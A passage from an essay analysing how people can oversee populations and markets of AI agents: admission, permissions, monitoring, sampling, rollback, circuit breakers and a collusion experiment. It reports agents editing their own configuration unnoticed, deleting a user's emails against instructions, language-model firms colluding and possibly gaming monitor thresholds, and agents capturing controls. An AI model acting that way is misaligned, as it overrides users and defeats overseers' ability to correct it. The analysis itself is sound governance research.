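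If the owner lacks such authority, the role may do more harm than good. In her 2019 article *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term for a person who takes the blame for an automated system they had little control over, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A powerless owner of a selector would protect the company from blame in the same way, and having somebody to blame might even make the company less careful.

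A fair test is therefore what a competent person in the role could have known and changed. The owner of the coating search would fail if they never asked how the coating affected skin, or if they ignored a clear trend. They would pass if an unknown chemical reaction caused the rashes years later. The company might still have to pay in that case, which is another reason to separate payment from blame.

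For a population inside one firm, a named owner with time, records and authority would close much of the responsibility gap. In a network of many firms' agents, each selector could have an owner while the network had none. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a shared "governance graph" for such networks, which would set out who may act, what others can observe, which actions carry penalties, and how to record and review evidence. This could give investigators a common record. Somebody with power over all the firms would still have to enforce it, and Critch's argument suggests that a firm whose owner acts cautiously alone may lose its place to another.

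## Which oversight points a population design keeps

An owner can answer for a population only if the population has oversight points, where people can see what is happening and change it. P5, the premise that the interfaces between components let people see where the system is going and change its course, depends on these points. A population design has seven, from the arrival of a new component to the release of a finished result.

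### Admission and permissions

In AlphaEvolve, admitting a component means choosing the language model, and the search cannot bring in another one. Whoever runs the loop can test the model beforehand and replace it later. The main drawback is a delay before each new model goes into use.

In an open market, admission takes far more work. OpenClaw is an AI agent whose users share add-ons, or "skills", through a public registry. Sheth and colleagues cite reports that OpenClaw passed 300,000 users within 60 days of launch, while the registry grew to more than 5,400 skills. A security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in the registry. If the skills arrived over those 60 days, that is about 90 a day. Reviewing each for an hour would have taken about 11 people working eight hours every day.

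*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests relying on digital credentials. For example, a marketplace could sign a record of an agent's completed sales, and a buyer's software could check the signature before dealing with that agent. Regulators could revoke the credentials of agents that break the rules. But a credential guarantees only what its issuer tested, and selection may favour agentic components that the test misses.

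Careful agents may also struggle to compete. Tomašev and colleagues point out in *Distributional AGI Safety* that safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive to run, so it can lose business to agents without them. They suggest safety certificates that let an agent charge more. This works only if buyers care how a result was produced, and many won't.

Permissions are probably the most dependable oversight point, because they limit a component whatever its aims are. People can read the list of permissions and shorten it. Tomašev and colleagues propose tying permissions to a registered role, so that a "data analyst" could query certain tables but not run code. Requests between the part of the market that runs code and the part that holds data would have to pass through a slow, monitored gateway.

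Tight permissions make the system less useful. A market of agents is valuable because it can affect the outside world, but every channel that lets it do so can also let harm out. Tomašev and colleagues call this the "leakage problem".

Selection can also loosen limits on permissions if wider access keeps producing better results. The most dangerous permission lets an agent change its own instructions and limits. Sheth and colleagues mention OpenClaw skills that let an agent edit its own configuration, prompts and memory without asking the user. In one reported case, an agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file. People noticed the change in its behaviour only two weeks later.

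### Messages between components

An operator who owns the whole population can record every message and block or rewrite any of them, but reading them all is much harder. The agents that attacked Hugging Face exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. One person spending 30 seconds on each would need about 580 hours, or more than 14 working weeks, to read them all.

Both groups of researchers therefore propose layered oversight. Sheth and colleagues would have inexpensive automated monitors screen everything and pass anything suspicious to more capable supervisors. Tomašev and colleagues describe three layers for a market of agents. Automated overseers would watch all activity and flag anomalies, a second set of systems could freeze an account or transaction while gathering evidence, and human experts would decide the most complex, novel or serious cases.

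Layers save human time but use more computing power, and every freeze delays somebody's work. They also make the experts dependent on the monitors, since nobody sees a case that the monitors fail to flag.

Reading messages also may not show where a population is going. In the coating search, one chemical family can take over the archive by chance, but each message might contain only the next parent compound and its score. A person could read every message and find nothing wrong. The direction appears only in the pattern over many rounds, and people will miss it unless someone is assigned to look for it.

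### The selector's measure

A person can redirect an entire search with one edit to the scoring code. No other oversight point gives a person so much influence for so little work, and in a population with one operator the scoring rule is also easy to read. But people can fully understand the rule and still not foresee which of its flaws a search will exploit. An audit by a second evaluator may later expose some of them.

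Sheth and colleagues suggest two ways to restrict what the selector may keep. The first allows only results within a set distance of those that people already know to be safe. The second, a "complexity budget", limits how much each result may differ from the one before.

A fixed boundary around known results limits how far the search can ever go, so it eventually stops finding anything new, but a limit on the size of each step doesn't cap the total distance. If each result may be at most 1% more complex than its parent, a result 100 steps later can be about 2.7 times as complex as the first (1.01¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.7).

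As a compromise, the boundary could move outwards whenever reviewers approve results near it. The search could then go on indefinitely, but only as fast as people could check it. It would also need a good measure of how far a result is from safe ones. That measure may be as hard to write as the original score, since a small change to a molecule, for example, can make it toxic.

Sheth and colleagues build on methods that come largely from reinforcement learning, where a system usually has a fixed task. They offer these methods as directions for research and haven't tested them on an open-ended system.

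### Inspecting the archive

The archive is the best place to look for an emergent direction, because it holds the kept results and their scores, and can also record their ancestry. People can compare early results with recent ones and remove those they don't want. In Picbreeder, an online project for evolving pictures, users chose which images would become parents, so human judgement guided every step.

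Few searches are slow enough for a person to check every iteration. Sheth and colleagues note that FunSearch, an earlier Google DeepMind program search, took about a million iterations to find a useful method for packing items into bins. At one minute per iteration, a person would need more than eight working years to check them all.

The alternative is to check a random sample. Suppose 1% of the kept results in a large archive are unacceptable, and a reviewer always recognises one on sight. The chance that *n* checks find at least one is

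> 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

If one result in 100 is unacceptable, a reviewer who checks 50 has about a 39% chance of finding an unacceptable one, so a reviewer who finds nothing wrong has learned rather little. A 95% chance requires 299 checks, or 2,995 if only one result in 1,000 is unacceptable.

A sample can also show that something is wrong with the search without finding every unacceptable result. If an archive of 10,000 results contained 100 unacceptable ones, a sample of 299 would find about three, leaving about 97 in the archive.

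Novelty makes the problem worse because reviewers may not recognise an unacceptable result when they see it. The table shows how the 1% example changes as reviewers recognise fewer unacceptable results.

| Share of unacceptable results that reviewers recognise | Chance that 299 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 299 |
| 50% | 78% | 598 |
| 20% | 45% | 1,497 |
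| 10% | 26% | 2,995 |

If reviewers recognise none of them, more checks won't help. An open-ended search pushes reviewers down this table unless they learn as fast as the search moves. Sheth and colleagues make a similar point about safety certificates. They define the risk of a future result as the harm an observer expects from it, given what the observer has seen so far. That risk can be below the acceptable limit for today's result and above it for a later one that nobody could have predicted. A clean sample from round 100 is therefore weak evidence about round 1,000.

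Slowing the search so reviewers can keep up may reduce its open-endedness less than it seems to, because results that people can no longer follow don't make the search more open-ended for them.

Reviewers can also focus on the results most likely to be unacceptable. Suppose 1% of the archive is unacceptable, and a quick test flags 5% of the archive, including half of the unacceptable results. One flagged result in ten is then unacceptable, and checking 29 of them gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. But if reviewers check only flagged results, the search can keep building on the unacceptable ones the test missed. Reviewers should therefore still check some results at random.

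Sheth and colleagues also propose overseers that learn alongside the search so they can judge new kinds of results. This might help reviewers keep up, but an overseer that keeps changing can drift, and people would then have to check it too.

### Rolling back a lineage

If an archive records ancestry, people can undo a mistake by removing the faulty result and everything descended from it. This is much more precise than undoing a mistake in a single agent that learns by changing its model's parameters. Developers can restore an earlier version of that model, but they lose everything it has learned since.

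Rollback works better the sooner somebody finds the fault. Suppose an exploit scores so well that the number of results carrying it doubles every five rounds. There are 4 to remove after 10 rounds, 32 after 25, and 1,024 after 50. The faults that the selector overrates most will therefore tend to have the most descendants.

Ancestry can also be too mixed to show which programs are faulty. Suppose each new program draws on four earlier ones picked at random from the archive, much as AlphaEvolve's prompts combine several. If 10% of the archive carries a fault, about 34% of new programs will have at least one faulty source (1 − 0.9⁴). If half the archive carries it, about 94% will. Many of these programs won't have inherited the fault, so deleting them all would throw away good work. It is better to rescore them with a corrected evaluator, as long as people know what was wrong with the old one.

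Rollback can't undo consequences that have already spread beyond the archive. Deleting a faulty program doesn't remove it from the computers of people who have copied it. Any model already trained on the archive may have learned the fault. If the search has published a recipe for a dangerous chemical, deleting the recipe won't make its readers forget it.

Sheth and colleagues list rollback and retraining as responses for ordinary AI systems. For open-ended ones, they instead recommend early intervention and "trajectory abortion", which means stopping a whole line of development before it does harm. This is sensible when the harm would be irreversible, but it is hard to know which line to stop, because the intermediate steps toward a good result may look useless or odd for many rounds.

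### Compute and pace

A single operator can see how much computing a search uses and can stop it by cutting off the supply. Stopping it early means fewer rounds and so fewer discoveries. The operator can also pause the search at fixed intervals for review, though a rival who doesn't pause may make the discoveries first.

Sheth and colleagues describe speed, novelty and safety as an "impossible triangle", in which improving any two makes the third worse. They illustrate this with OpenClaw's growth but don't prove it. Better checking seems to be a counterexample, because when a program such as Lean can verify a proof in seconds, a search can run faster without letting through more false proofs. The trade-off is more convincing if the quality of checking stays the same. It also depends on the stakes, and Sheth and colleagues would accept weaker guarantees for art and games than for drug discovery.

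In the sampling example, problems in a faster search are just as easy to detect, but they do more damage first. A check of 299 results has the same 95% chance of finding a problem whether the search keeps 10,000 results a week or 100,000, but by the end of the week the faster search has kept 1,000 unacceptable results instead of 100.

In a market where agents have many owners, no one person can set the pace. Tomašev and colleagues compare such a market to high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell shares in fractions of a second. Automated trading is thought to have set off the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden collapse in US share prices. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that people must put safeguards in place beforehand, because they will often be unable to oversee the agents in real time.

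*Distributional AGI Safety* proposes circuit breakers like those on stock exchanges. If trade between agents suddenly sped up, or one group started to monopolise resources, the market would raise fees or slow down particular agents. In a serious case, it would pause all non-essential activity until somebody had found the cause.

Stopping one agent may not stop its work, because it may have passed tasks to others. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want the market to track every delegated task and provide a safe way to resume if the stop turns out to be unnecessary. Even an agent working alone can be hard to stop. Sheth and colleagues cite a report of an OpenClaw agent that began deleting a user's emails. The user had told it to ask first, but the agent lost that instruction when it compressed its working memory, and the user couldn't halt it remotely.

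### Approval for release

Release is the last chance to prevent harm, and a check at this stage can work even if every earlier one has failed. The company in the coating example could still have tested the fabric on people's skin before selling any jackets. Testing would have taken time and might have kept a good product off the market, but it wouldn't have made the search less novel. Separating duties also helps, because people who didn't run the search have less reason to approve its results without scrutiny.

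But a release test is another imperfect measure, and people design it for harms they have thought of. The company would have caught the rashes only if it had tested for them. The less familiar a product is, the less likely the standard tests are to cover what can go wrong.

Approval also requires work to stop while somebody decides. A circuit design allows for this because an engineer has to build the circuit before it can do anything. A group of agents that trades or negotiates affects the world with every action. Tomašev and colleagues want people to verify such outputs before they take effect, but acknowledge that there may be too many to check and that a capable system might overwhelm or manipulate the people checking them.

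### One operator, many owners or a single agent

P5 is much stronger when one organisation runs the population than in an open market. The table compares both with a single open-ended agent.

| Oversight point | Population with one operator | Open market of components | Single open-ended agent | Objection that weakens it most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | The operator tests each model | Anyone can join unless a registry checks them | The developer tests one model, and again after updates | Selection favours agency |
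| Permissions | The operator gives each component narrow access | Each owner sets its own | The operator sets them, but the agent needs wide access | Selection favours agency |
| Messages | Complete records, though too many to read | Each firm sees its own part | Actions and written reasoning, but few internal steps | Nobody answers for the direction |
| Measure | Easy to read and change | Many buyers decide, each by their own standard | The developer sets the training reward, but the agent's own goals are hard to read | The measure is wrong |
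| Archive | People can inspect and remove single results | Copies belong to many firms | People can edit saved notes and skills, but not easily what the model has learned | The measure is wrong |
| Compute and pace | One operator can stop everything | Each owner can stop only its own agents | One operator can stop everything | Nobody answers for the direction |
| Release | A person can test each product | Many actions take effect at once | A person can test products, but not every action along the way | The measure is wrong |

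When there is one operator, a population offers better access than a single agent to permissions, the measure and the archive, and roughly equal control over compute. This supports the claim that a population can be easier to govern. But people may not use this access well, since most of these oversight points require somebody with time to look.

Even a population with one operator lacks two things that a single agent has. The first is a plan that people can read. People can ask an agent what it intends to do over the next month and check its answer, which may be false, against what it does. A population that changes through selection has no such plan, so people have to infer where it is heading from what it has already done.

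The other oversight point is a component whose aims researchers can examine. If they suspect an agent of having a bad goal, they can test it in many situations and study its internal workings. But if a population keeps toxic compounds because its measure ignores toxicity, they won't find the cause by examining the language model's aims.

An open market also loses the off switch. Suppose 50 firms run agents in a network, and each has an independent 95% chance of complying with a request to stop. The chance that all 50 comply is about 8% (0.95⁵⁰). The firms that refuse may take over the business of those that stop. Anyone who wants a switch for the whole market has to build it into the market's rules before an emergency.

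### Sandbox markets

Tomašev and colleagues' main proposal is to build such a market deliberately. Their "sandbox economy" is a set of digital markets in which agents trade with each other behind a boundary. The boundary is permeable if events inside can affect the human economy and vice versa. Tomašev and colleagues expect a large and highly permeable agent economy to emerge without anyone designing it, unless people intervene.

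A designed market would give every agent, including those created by other agents, an identity tied to a legal owner. It would record their actions in a log that nobody could alter. Before taking on a high-risk task, an agent would have to put down a deposit, which it would lose if an independent overseer found its conduct malicious or negligent.

Tomašev and colleagues would also charge agents for harmful side effects. In their example, an agent that fills a shared database with 95% redundant information pays a high fee, because the redundancy makes the database slower and less accurate for everyone else. In open-ended discovery, this fee would reward novelty, and a selector that rewards novelty can collect harmful results too. Tomašev and colleagues accept that redundancy is sometimes useful and that the fee would need adapting to each problem.

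Some researchers argue that a multi-agent system may be "a more governable substrate" than a single AGI, because people would regulate visible transactions in a market of agents instead of hidden thought. They have not run such a market, and they acknowledge that many of its safeguards still need to be developed.

The closest thing to a test is an experiment in which Pierucci and colleagues tried their governance graph on a simulated market. Two firms, each run by a language model, repeatedly decided how much to make of different products. The more they made, the lower the price. Each firm could see past prices and quantities but couldn't message the other. They could still collude by specialising in different products, giving each a near-monopoly.

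Pierucci and colleagues compared three versions of the market. The first had no rules against collusion, and the second gave the firms a written ban on it. In the third, one program watched for signs of collusion and another issued warnings, fines and suspensions. The fines were 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit. They ran each version 90 times, using three models and the three possible pairings of them.

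| Version of the market | Runs with severe collusion | Average collusion rating (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 50.0% | 3.10 |
| Written ban | 44.4% | 3.02 |
| Ban with enforcement | 5.6% | 1.82 |

The written ban had no reliable effect, and two GPT-5 Mini firms colluded more with it than without it. Enforcement reduced collusion in every combination of models. It led to 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and 81 of the 90 runs had at least one warning or penalty. With enforcement, the firms' total profits were about 16% lower than without rules, probably because of both the fines and the loss of monopoly profits.

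This is good evidence that people can steer a group of agents by changing the rules around them, without changing the agents or reading their thoughts. It also shows that permission to read messages isn't enough, because these firms coordinated without sending any. But the designers knew what to watch for because economists can calculate what competition between two such firms should look like, and nobody can do that for the course of an open-ended search.

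The collusion rating also used market concentration and specialisation, two of the things the program punished. A firm that found another way to keep prices high might have escaped both the fines and the rating. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that agents may learn to game fixed thresholds, and call for tests with more firms and direct communication.

Tomašev and colleagues would keep the exact triggers secret and change them over time, as financial auditors do, to prevent gaming. Pierucci and colleagues favour public rules, which outsiders can inspect. A market could do some of both by publishing what it forbids and how it punishes offenders, but not the exact threshold for an investigation. The notices in the experiment did roughly this. The examples that Pierucci and colleagues print list the kinds of behaviour being watched, and one states the penalty rate, but none gives the thresholds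 that trigger a review.

Whoever runs the identity register, the log and the circuit breakers would have great power over the market. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a company, or even a powerful group of agents, could capture these controls and disable them or use them against others. Independent overseers would reduce this risk, but requiring several of them to agree could slow an emergency stop.

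The hardest part may be getting everyone to take part. Tomašev and colleagues note that no single actor controls how permeable an agent economy is, because its permeability depends on the choices of everyone who connects to it. They recommend starting with small supervised trials, such as managing a university campus's energy grid, a city's delivery vehicles or a farming district's water. Each trial would probably have one authority that could shut it down, so the trials could test the logs and circuit breakers but not whether 50 competing owners would agree to use them.
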